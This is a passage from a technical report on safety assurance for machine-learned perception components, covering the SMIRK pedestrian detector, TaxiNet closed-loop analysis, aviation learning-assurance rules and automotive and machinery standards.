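|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly found, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% (3% in the results) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

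The component must also estimate position to within 50 cm and process at least ten images a second. SMIRK met both requirements easily, and its largest position error was 12.8 cm. For robustness, the component must find upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. The team added the requirements on size and appearance after reviewers from several organisations formally inspected the requirements document. This inspection was a manual form of intent verification.

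The case is inconsistent about the last row of the table. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image runs to have more than one miss, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector switched on, 2.3% of runs had more than one miss, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements.

Where the limits came from matters more than this slip. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in the York guidance, then confirmed in feasibility studies and simulated driving that it suited SMIRK. This shows that a detector can reach 93% and that the simulated car usually stops when its detector does so. But they did not derive the number of images a detector may get wrong from a tolerable number of deaths. The percentage also depends on which images are counted. The denominator includes nearly 6,000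 images with neither a correctly boxed pedestrian nor a missed one, most of them showing other objects, so even a perfect detector would have scored about 96%.

The data came from the simulator too. Eight human figures each walked or ran through 616 scenarios, crossing the road at various angles and speeds or moving along it. Simple shapes such as cones and cubes represented everything that is not a pedestrian. The team trained the detector on three of the figures (a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual dress) and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification.

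The team tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations to cover every pairing of the main conditions. The car avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hardly slowed when it braked. In the other, the car hit the pedestrian at about 3 metres per second. The component had recognised the pedestrian in the first possible image in all 25 scenarios, so better perception would not have prevented either collision. SMIRK never braked for any of the simple shapes.

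Borg and colleagues claim to have provided sufficient evidence that the component is safe within its design domain, which is very small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line. They say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes barely vary apart from drifting clouds and contain only scripted objects, so the network has been exposed to hardly anything that might be mistaken for a person. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The safety case also leaves out deliberate attacks and any interaction with the car's other assistance systems. Even with these limits, the safety case became large, and one for city traffic would also have to cover everything this one leaves out.

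### Why an average error rate is not enough

The table shows a trade-off between false detections and missed pedestrians that an average can hide. Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK had too many false detections. Adding the detector cut them from 330 to 23 within 80 metres, but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, because it rejected people whom the first network had correctly found. All 2,762 of these rejections happened within 50 metres of the car, where a miss is most dangerous.

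The rejections were also concentrated on one person. In the published breakdown by type of pedestrian, 2,546 of the 2,762 were of male pedestrians, and the only man in the verification data was the construction worker. The businesswoman accounted for 13. Since each figure went through the same scenarios, the worker should appear in about a third of the images within 50 metres, or some 30,700. That would mean the anomaly detector rejected him in a little over 8% of his images, which is above the 7% limit that the component as a whole met comfortably. He probably looked too unlike the three figures in the training data, none of whom wore work clothes. Borg and colleagues checked children separately because they considered them the most troublesome group, and the component passed.

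Even a few rejections like these may matter, because SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If it rejects an object in one image, it won't brake for that object later. The car stopped in all four system tests with the worker, but we can't learn much from four runs about something that affects 8% of images.

Misses also cluster in time. If a detector missed people independently in each image with probability p, the chance of two or more misses in a run of five would be roughly

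10 p²

when p is small. (Ten is the number of ways to choose two images out of five.) SMIRK's detector on its own missed 210 pedestrians in 158,066 images, so p is about 0.0013 and the formula gives about three bad runs among the 152,395 that the team examined. There were 201. This is what one would expect of a camera that takes ten pictures a second, since a person whom the detector misses at one moment looks much the same a tenth of a second later. An engineer who multiplied the per-image error rates together would have underestimated the danger by a factor of about 70.

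The importance of an error also depends on where it happens. SMIRK's detector missed the child in about a quarter of the images taken from more than 80 metres away. Those misses lower its overall score, but they are outside the design domain, and the car would normally get closer images in time to brake.

In the 2018 Uber crash, the sensors detected the pedestrian, but changing labels kept the tracker from predicting her path. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, who cite the official investigation, the lidar's label was still changing shortly before impact, from "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds to "unknown" at 1.5 and back to "bicycle" at 1.2. Tracking software estimates where an object is heading from its successive positions, so it must treat them as belonging to the same object. If a change of label makes the software start again, it may never collect enough positions to predict that a slow-moving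 object is about to cross the car's path.

At each of those moments, the system would have passed a test that checked only whether the sensors had registered an object. Its labelling accuracy would have been poor, but that figure would not have revealed the danger either, because a consistently wrong label might have done less harm than a changing one. If the system had labelled the object "bicycle" throughout, the tracker would have had one object to follow. A useful requirement for this system would have been to limit how often a label may change, or to keep an object's history in the tracker when it does. Bloomfield and Rushby add that nobody knows how to provide assurance even for the better methods of combining sensors that developers use now.

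### Carrying error rates up to the system

Engineers can assess which errors matter by modelling the whole loop, in which the learned component's errors affect what the system does next and therefore the input the component receives next. Researchers have tried this on TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing.

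*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from TaxiNet's results on 11,108 images. It sorts the aircraft's sideways position into five classes and its heading into three, and counts how often the network confuses one class with another. TaxiNet chose the right position class in 62.39% of the images and the right heading class in 69.99%. A separate run-time check, meant to screen out unreliable answers, accepted 9,125 of the images.

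The confusions are far from random, although these scores look very poor for an aircraft. The counts suggest that the position classes, numbered 0 to 4, run across the taxiway in the order 3, 1, 0, 2, 4, with 0 in the middle. On that reading, the aircraft was off-centre in 7,024 images. The network placed it in the centre in 3,108 of them, but on the wrong side of the line in only 8. When an aircraft is slightly to one side and the network classifies it as centred, the steering misses one chance to correct but gets another with the next image. A wrong-side error steers the aircraft further away from the centre, but a single accuracy score counts the two errors equally.

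The closed-loop calculation treats them differently. Let s be the aircraft's true state (position and heading) and ŝ the network's estimate, and let C(ŝ | s) be the share of images in state s for which the network gave ŝ. The controller steers according to ŝ, and the aircraft moves from s to a new state s′. The probability of being in s′ one step later is then

P(s′ at step t+1) = Σ P(s at step t) · C(ŝ | s)

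where the sum covers every pair of s and ŝ that leads to s′. Repeating this step by step gives the probability that the aircraft has left the taxiway by the end of a run. The method never looks inside the network. It uses only the table of confusions, which engineers can measure, and a model of how the aircraft steers, which they can write down from physics.

The model draws a new error independently at every step, as if successive images were unrelated. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark groups and giving each group its own confusion matrix. Using a single matrix, as before, in effect redrew the lighting at every step, so it could change several times during one short taxi.

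A made-up example gives an idea of how much this can matter. Suppose the network errs in 1% of bright images and 20% of dark ones, half of all runs are dark, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after five errors in a row. The pooled error rate is 10.5%, so the single table gives

0.105⁵ ≈ 0.000013

for any five successive images. But in reality a run is either bright or dark throughout, and the figure is

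½ × 0.01⁵ + ½ × 0.20⁵ ≈ 0.00016

which is about twelve times higher. Separate tables correct for lighting only. A worn stretch of paint or a patch of wet tarmac can also mislead the network for several images in a row, and engineers have to know of such a condition before they can make a table for it.

Engineers could also use this calculation to write requirements, by fixing a tolerable probability of leaving the taxiway and searching for the confusion tables that achieve it. The requirement on the network would then be a set of limits rather than a single accuracy figure. For example, it might permit very few wrong-side errors in any lighting, permit many more reports of "centre" when the aircraft is slightly off, and cap the number of images in a row that the network may get wrong. Testers would need enough images of each condition, including rare ones, to check each limit separately.

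## Evidence from development records: the aviation approach

Once engineers have set limits for a learned component, they need evidence that it stays within them. One kind is the record of the component's development. Aviation regulators have relied on such records for decades when approving ordinary software, and those in Europe are now trying to extend the practice to neural networks.

### How ordinary aircraft software gets approved

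Before anyone writes code, safety engineers work out what would happen if a function failed. The consequences determine the software's design assurance level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, lists objectives for developers. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), the level determines which objectives apply and how much of the checking has to be independent.

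Suppose the software has to sound a warning if an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Developers break this into detailed requirements, such as ignoring an altimeter reading that is more than a second old, and write code for each one. Reviewers trace from requirements to code and from code to requirements, and may find a requirement that nobody coded or a line that no requirement called for. Testers derive their tests from the requirements. The tests include equipment failures and invalid inputs, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes. Testers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. If some lines never ran, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the lines may not belong there.

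Aviation regulators rely on how thoroughly reviewers have searched the design and code for faults, rather than on a failure rate. Under DO-178C, developing software to a given level does not justify assigning it a failure rate.

### Where the method breaks down

Reviewers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements in this way. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, describes the weights as a low-level design that a machine developed. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) adds that the weights matter at least as much as the code that processes them, so approving the code alone would leave out most of what determines the output.

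Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests run, also fails for neural networks. In conventional software, a branch that handles a failed altimeter runs only when a test includes a failed altimeter, so testers can use coverage to check whether they have tried that case. A typical network does nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. For example, one picture of an empty sky could give an aircraft detector full coverage without testing whether it can detect an aircraft.

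The problem is smaller at the lower levels, where DO-178C requires less. Developers must check source code against detailed requirements and measure structural coverage at level C, but not at level D. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* argues that a learned component can meet all the level D objectives. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) analysed 23 level C objectives for a network that reads airport signs, leaving out those that machine learning hardly affects. The developers met 14 directly. For four objectives about testing the executable code, they tested the network model instead. They justified the last five through the design of the surrounding system, so even this fairly successful attempt relied partly on the dependability perspective.

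### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill the gap with learning assurance. Applicants must plan and carry out work to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs as required, generalises, and is robust enough. AIN's *Joint machine learning and neural network study support EASA guidance* (2021) reported that EASA developed its early guidance partly through two studies with Daedalean, which builds AI for aircraft.

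The work applies to a "machine learning constituent". SAE International and EUROCAE define this as one or more models, plus the data processing they need, grouped into a bounded set that engineers treat as a single entity for assurance. The term is close in meaning to "learned component" in this report.

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V for data, training and verification of the trained model, which turns the drawing into a W. The table follows this process for a camera system that detects other aircraft. The records are the kinds EASA expects, and the errors are invented.

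| Step | Record | An error that a reviewer could find |
|---|---|---|
| Define the component's requirements and domain | Conditions and their ranges, traced to the conditions in which the whole system operates | The aircraft may fly at dusk, but the component's domain covers only full daylight |
| Collect and label data | Quality requirements, sources, label checks, and the division into training, validation and test sets | Images from one flight are in both the training and the test set |
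| Train the model | Network design, settings, software versions and training runs | Developers chose among fifty networks by their scores on the final test images |
| Verify the trained model | Results on independent data, compared with each requirement | Misses are concentrated among aircraft seen against snow |
| Move the model to aircraft hardware | Every conversion, with a comparison of the model before and after | The converted model misses distant aircraft that the original found |
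| Verify it within the system | Results with the real camera, computer and displays | Warnings arrive too late for the pilot to turn |

Some of these errors would never show up in the component's test score. If neighbouring images from one flight are in both the training and the test set, the network is tested on images very similar to those it was trained on, and its score will be too high. A reviewer can discover this only by checking where the images came from.

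The record also has to link each version of the model to the data and training run that produced it. After an incident, engineers could use the record to find out which model was on board and whether its training data had included similar conditions. They could also confirm that the supplier had delivered the same model it had tested.

### What data records can catch

Descriptions of a system's operating conditions are usually too coarse to guide data collection. "Daylight, in good visibility" might be enough for a pilot's manual, but the people collecting images need to know the angle of the sun, the size of the other aircraft in pixels and its contrast with the background. EASA therefore requires a separate operational design domain for the learned component, more detailed than the whole system's. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based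 Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that this domain sets the requirements for data quality and gives reviewers a reference for checking the data. The domain specifies the ranges of conditions and how often they occur, so reviewers can check whether the data are both complete and representative.

Completeness is hard to achieve even when the list of conditions is short. With six conditions, each divided into five ranges, there are

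5⁶ = 15,625

combinations. A collection of 200,000 images has about 13 for each combination on average, but flights don't spread themselves evenly, and many combinations will have none. A data record makes these gaps visible. Engineers can then collect more images, narrow the domain, or argue that a particular combination is harmless.

A reviewer cannot use the record to find a condition that nobody thought to list. In SMIRK, the simulated braking system, the training data included no one in work clothes, and the anomaly detector later rejected many images of a construction worker. A reviewer would have seen this gap in a count of training images by clothing, but not in a count by distance and walking speed.

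EASA also expects applicants to define and verify the accuracy of the labels. Suppose labellers overlooked one distant aircraft in fifty, in both the training and the test images. A network that learned to overlook the same aircraft would not score lower on the test for missing them. Engineers can estimate how common such errors are by having a second team label a sample independently, though both teams may miss the faintest aircraft.

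Werner and colleagues note that EASA sets the objectives but does not specify which tools or methods applicants should use. Two companies could therefore both claim that their data is complete after checking it to very different depths, and a regulator would have to judge each case. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes MLEAP, a two-year research project that looked for concrete ways to meet the learning assurance objectives. One of those objectives requires numerical bounds on generalisation, which are a matter for testing.

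### From the training computer to the aircraft

Developers train networks on powerful computers with large software libraries, most of which were not written to aviation standards. EASA separates this work from inference, which means running the finished model. Training ends before approval, and the weights installed in the aircraft stay fixed. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must identify the training hardware and software, but need to qualify them (show that they are reliable enough for the purpose) only if they want credit for them. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen model.

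Learning assurance therefore depends less on process than its name suggests. A bug in a training library may produce a poor network, but applicants who can show that the trained network is good don't have to prove that the library has no such bugs. They do have to qualify the library if they argue that the network is good because the training process reliably produces good networks.

The frozen model may still change on its way into the aircraft. Training computers often store each weight to about seven significant digits, whereas a small aircraft computer may allow only 256 possible values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are then about 0.008 apart, and rounding moves each weight by up to 0.004. For a unit that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, random rounding errors typically shift the total by about

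√1000 × 0.008 / √12 ≈ 0.07

Most images will get the same answer as before, but a distant aircraft that scored just above the detection threshold may now score just below it. Overall accuracy might hardly change, because scores for other images rise above the threshold, so engineers should compare the two versions image by image as well as on average.

EASA requires applicants to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If they later change the aircraft computer, they must work out which evidence to produce again. Under the draft joint standard, engineers can check that each piece of software or hardware meets its own requirements, but Bezzecchi and colleagues say they can assess whether the installed model still matches the trained one only after putting the pieces together.

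### The limits regulators set

At first, EASA will accept only learned components that contain no items at level A or B. It also limits early applications to offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples and it stops learning before it enters service. The joint committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and it has adopted similar limits for the first issue of its standard.

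These limits keep learned components out of the functions where Bloomfield and Rushby's objection is most convincing, so aviation's acceptance of learning assurance at level C would not refute that objection.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a second rule, under which EASA does not lower a learned component's assurance level merely because the component is part of a larger system. If the component has level C, its developers must do all the work for level C. A specific, independent guard is a stronger reason to reduce that work, and *Runway Sign Classifier* used the surrounding design in this way for five of its objectives.

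AIA, the trade association of the American aerospace industry, wants regulators to judge AI by its role in the system and to apply the same safety requirements as for a conventional system with the same risk. Regulators already come close to this at levels C and D. At levels A and B, equal requirements would not help applicants much, because regulators and industry have not agreed on what could replace the detailed review of a readable design.

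### The Collins cruise-altitude adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications rather than general guidance. Its 2024 roadmap proposes using existing approval processes wherever they work, starting with less critical functions, and approving "learned" systems before any that keep learning in service. The best-known case is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics company Collins Aerospace.

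The function suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins used a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. "We started small," one participant said in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function has level D, so Collins and the FAA chose it to work out what evidence a neural network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

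Collins began with a white paper in three parts. The first described the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain. The second covered the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings. The third gave test results to show that the trained network met the accuracy, reliability and other requirements for an advisory function.

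The FAA assessed this through its issue paper process, which it uses when an application raises a question that existing guidance does not answer. The FAA and the applicant agreed on a method of compliance, meaning how the new kinds of evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The approved issue paper covers the network's use under several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not accept the network's being only part of a larger piece of software as a reason to relax its requirements.

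Bezzecchi and colleagues see the case as proof that new algorithms can pass through existing processes. One of them, Darren Cofer, works for Collins. They describe the kinds of evidence but not the measured error rates. An issue paper also only establishes how to show compliance and does not approve equipment for sale.

The function was also unusually easy to assess. A conventional algorithm already existed, so engineers could presumably compute the correct altitude for any combination of inputs and compare it with the network's output. No such algorithm exists for recognising a pedestrian or a distant aircraft. The case shows that a regulator can accept learning records and test results at level D, but it is little evidence about a perception network at a higher level.

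### Process evidence and product evidence

The joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to give applicants one method that both regulators accept. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft puts more emphasis on how developers build a model than on evaluating the model they deploy. The FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence. The table lists questions that apply these characteristics to an altitude adviser like the one from Collins.

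| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | How closely does the network reproduce the altitudes in its data? |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain and outside it | What does it recommend if the aircraft is heavier than any in the domain? |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error in use | How far off will it be on new flights? |
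| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | How sure can engineers be that an altitude is within 1,000 feet of the best one? |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes slightly | Does an extra 100 kg of fuel move the recommendation by 4,000 feet? |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values | Do the data include light aircraft loads in very cold air? |

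In an FAA-sponsored report, GE Research finds that traditional process-based approval is insufficient for machine learning and examines an alternative called the Overarching Properties. These are intent, correctness and innocuity, the same three checks that Bloomfield and Rushby use. Under this approach, applicants argue that the finished product has these properties instead of showing that they completed a prescribed list of activities.

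The committee gave a partial answer when it presented the draft to the FAA in August 2025, though it did not call its remarks a reply. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as "performance-based" and equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting a stated amount of error. System-level requirements govern performance, data quality and the development process. The process is meant to limit development errors and unintended behaviour, and developers must do more of it when a failure would be more serious. They can't use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for a level above C.

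This answer is partly convincing, because EASA's process includes tests on independent data and the draft standard includes verification of the trained model, so both require more than paperwork. But the presentation also claims that a deployed model is software and is therefore "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. A detector that misses 3% of aircraft is correct only if the requirement allows a 3% miss rate. The significance of a pass therefore depends on the allowed rate and on how well the test measured the actual rate, and the FAA wants applicants to state both.

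The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. Precision is agreement with the expected outputs in the data, so it will look excellent if the network has learned the labellers' mistakes. An expected error calculated from test images is too low if developers used those images to choose the network. Only records of the data and development can rule out these problems. But the records contain no failure rate until somebody measures the finished model. The FAA's concern is therefore a good reason to require more product evidence, but applicants will still need the process records to interpret it.

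### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The joint standard is late. The committee's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, as is an analysis of what reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would require.

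EASA's rules are also unfinished. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and a second proposal will adapt these standards to particular areas of aviation. AVweb reported in September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

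In the meantime, applicants can use EASA's concept papers, which are guidance rather than law. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules and logic), and extends to "advanced automation", where a person may be remote or absent. Including a technique in a concept paper does not mean that EASA is ready to approve products that use it.

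As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public report of EASA approving a learned component. Forecasts of a first approval have repeatedly proved too early. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* reported that Daedalean's camera system for spotting other aircraft, intended for level C, had passed two of four audits and should receive approval by the end of that year. That October, AOPA, the American aircraft owners' and pilots' association, wrote that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. A news summary in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* then gave early 2026 as a possible approval date for a traffic detector.

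In July 2026, EASA approved a runway-overrun alerting system for Embraer's E2 jets. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) describes algorithms that use the aircraft's speed, mass, flap setting and braking ability along with the state of the runway. It mentions no machine learning, and conventional software can do this calculation. The approval could easily be mistaken for EASA's first approval of an AI system because Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had named runway-overrun alerting as a likely first use of AI.

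### Does a good process predict a low failure rate?

There is no direct evidence from service that learning assurance makes learned components in aviation fail less often. Researchers would need to compare the failure rates of components built with and without it, and regulators have approved too few components, if any, for such a comparison.

The closest evidence comes from flight tests of a network that guides pilots to a runway, described in AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. The project also assessed the W-shaped process. The network recognised runways from its training data and runways that were not in it. This is encouraging, but the tests covered one system from an experienced developer, and nobody built a second system without the process for comparison.

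The long service record of conventional software is consistent with the idea that careful development works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the development process. Repairs made after deployment, experienced engineers and backup equipment could also account for part of the record.

Even if the process works for conventional software, the reasoning only partly applies to learned components. A short program can be free of faults, and each review that finds nothing makes this more plausible. But a perception network almost certainly makes some errors, and its developers usually know this from their own tests. Good records can still support the narrower claim that the network's measured error rate is trustworthy, by showing that the test images were new to it, the labels were right and the tested model is the one in the aircraft.

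## What standards for cars, machinery, medical devices and the EU AI Act accept

Aviation regulators intend, for now, to accept learned components only up to level C. Most standards in other industries set no such limit and allow at least some assurance credit for a learned component. They differ in the evidence they require and in who decides how often the component may fail.

### Machinery: can existing safety standards cope?

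Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a protective system working correctly, such as a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses the beam. The basic standard, IEC 61508, was written with ordinary code in mind, and the standards for cars, process plants and factory machines build on it.

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards has an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report offers advice rather than requirements, and its main tool is a scheme that sorts AI by how people use it and how well existing standards fit it. The table shows the usage levels, with some invented examples.

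| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network that triggers a robot's protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Software that diagnoses a worn sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, with automated decisions possible in the resulting function | A tool that generates shutdown logic |
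| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A route planner isolated from the emergency stop |

The other scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. Nobody knows of such methods for Class III. A Class III component is therefore acceptable only at Level D, where the class makes no difference because the safety function doesn't depend on the AI. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning during use.

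A small decision tree can be Class I, even if it was learned from data. Suppose an algorithm has learned when to switch off a motor, and the resulting tree applies three yes-or-no tests, to temperature, current and vibration. It has at most 2³ = 8 outcomes, and an engineer can compare each of them with what she knows about motors. TR 5469 allows such a tree to be Class I when engineers analyse and verify what the algorithm has learned. The class depends on whether people can review the result, so a learned component can earn full credit in the ordinary way if it is simple enough. But a tree that applies twenty tests in a row can have 2²⁰ outcomes, over a million, and TR 5469 warns that decision trees in real applications soon become too complex to understand.

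In a deep vision network, the software libraries that do the arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. TR 5469 works through two examples, a camera network for a self-driving car and one for a warehouse robot, and puts both in Class II at Level A1. The robot's network turns camera images into a map of distances, and ordinary software stops the motor if something is too close. Because this protective stop relies on these distances, the network would get a great deal of assurance credit.

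To justify Class II, engineers list the properties the network needs and find methods for each. For the car, one property is that someone can specify what the network should recognise. The suggested evidence for the labels includes having every image labelled by two independent labellers and a random 10% by a third. For the robot, engineers have to define a correct output, measure performance on pixels, images and sequences, and decide in advance when they will have tested enough.

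These are sensible steps, but the examples give no pass marks, and having a method doesn't show that the method is strong enough. A third labeller may catch a carelessly drawn box, but her check doesn't show whether the network will recognise a person in an unusual costume. An assessor who shares Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about large networks could put the same car network in Class III when the system needs strong assurance. The two sides can use the scheme's terms to describe their disagreement, but the scheme doesn't resolve it.

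Developers can avoid the question by choosing Level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes AI that shows operators where leaked gas is likely to spread, and notes that existing risk reduction measures suffice at this level. This is a clear example of the dependability perspective. However, the AI must actually be separate from the safety system. If operators began to rely on the predictions and ventilated a room later than before, the gas alarm might have to act more often. The AI would then belong at Level C, because it would change the demands on a safety system.

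Adding a human supervisor does not reliably solve the problem either. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who can't see black ice, doesn't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

A planned successor, TS 22440, would turn some of this advice into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because the general functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to DIN, the German standards body, the first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The second will contain guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee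 draft in October 2026, so developers cannot yet show compliance with a finished version.

### Cars: broken parts and inadequate ones

Car makers have long used ISO 26262 to deal with faults, such as a failed chip or a bug in the braking code. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that are dangerous even when nothing has broken. For example, when low sun blinds a camera and the car fails to brake, every part may be working as designed. Most misses by a pedestrian detector are of this kind.

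ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI. According to BSI, it is meant to fill gaps in ISO 26262 while staying compatible with both older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a system that estimates a battery's charge and explains how the three standards fit together. Engineers start with safety requirements for the vehicle function and pass some of them down to the "AI system", which contains one or more AI components. If the AI system cannot meet the requirements passed to it, they revise the requirements and the design of the surrounding system.

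As in AMLAS, engineers then have to turn these requirements into measurable ones. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what goes into this step, including a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses found during operation. For example, if analysis shows that low sun hides pedestrians, engineers could set a separate limit on missed pedestrians at low sun angles and require the car to slow down when the camera is dazzled.

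ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), allows developers to rely on a learned component for safety. It describes properties of AI systems that they can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The August 2024 draft covers evidence from the design and checking of data sets, tests of the component and of the integrated AI system, confidence in the training software, and monitoring in the field. But the document addresses machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods, such as deep neural networks, so a developer with a large vision network can use it to structure her argument but has to justify the methods herself.

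The specification will change. By June 2026 ISO had already marked it for revision.

Some researchers would rather base the safety argument on a monitor than on the network itself. ISO 26262 grades safety functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding, and *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) calls compliance at the upper grades a major hurdle for AI perception. The paper proposes a monitor that checks the network's behaviour against formal rules while the car runs, and presents the monitor as the safety mechanism that assessors can verify. It claims this gives a clear path to certification. However, any such monitor needs some way to detect a cyclist whom the network has missed.

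UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case for the whole product and an independent assessor to examine it. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must address, including some specific to machine learning, but it doesn't prescribe a failure rate or a number of test miles. The developer can rely on a detector as far as she can justify, and can also argue that a guard makes the detector's errors harmless. After launch, she must keep measuring whether the assumptions in the case still hold.

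### Objectives for the component itself

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, sets more detailed objectives for learned components in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B). The guidance divides the task into three levels. The platform level covers what the whole product should do, the architecture level covers how the product tolerates faults, and the computation level covers how developers prevent faults in the learned algorithm and its software and hardware. A project that follows the guidance therefore needs evidence from both the trustworthiness and the dependability perspectives.

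At the computation level, four objectives concern data. Developers must show that they acquired and controlled the data appropriately, that processing did not introduce errors, that the data capture the required behaviour, and that the system is protected against harmful differences between training and use. Each objective comes with suggestions, which for the first include looking for samples that are probably mislabelled and protecting externally supplied data against deliberate tampering.

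The third objective is hardest to check because the data contain the requirements only implicitly. For example, the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that a detector for British traffic signs may be more robust if its training set also includes signs from other countries. A reviewer can't check that choice against a written list, so the developer has to argue that the selected data suit the task.

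Users must interpret words such as "appropriate" themselves, then explain and justify their interpretation. The working group gives an example of how to require less evidence for less critical systems. It acknowledges that its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and are not yet "proven through use", although several projects have applied them.

DNV's recommended practice applies more widely, to any system with an AI component. It treats a component as a combination of models, data, algorithms and their implementation, and calls for structured, modular arguments. According to Operations Engineer, the practice includes guidance on a probabilistic model for assessing how uncertainty about a component affects claims about the system. It also covers "knowledge strength", the quality of the knowledge behind a claim. For example, if two detectors each missed 2% of pedestrians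 in tests, one on 50 images and the other on 50,000, an engineer could justify much more confidence in the second estimate.

DNV also considers how much authority and independence a component has. It holds that more human oversight does not always reduce risk, because some AI components do a task better or faster than people. That argument could justify giving a component more assurance credit, provided someone has measured the performance of both the component and the people it would replace.

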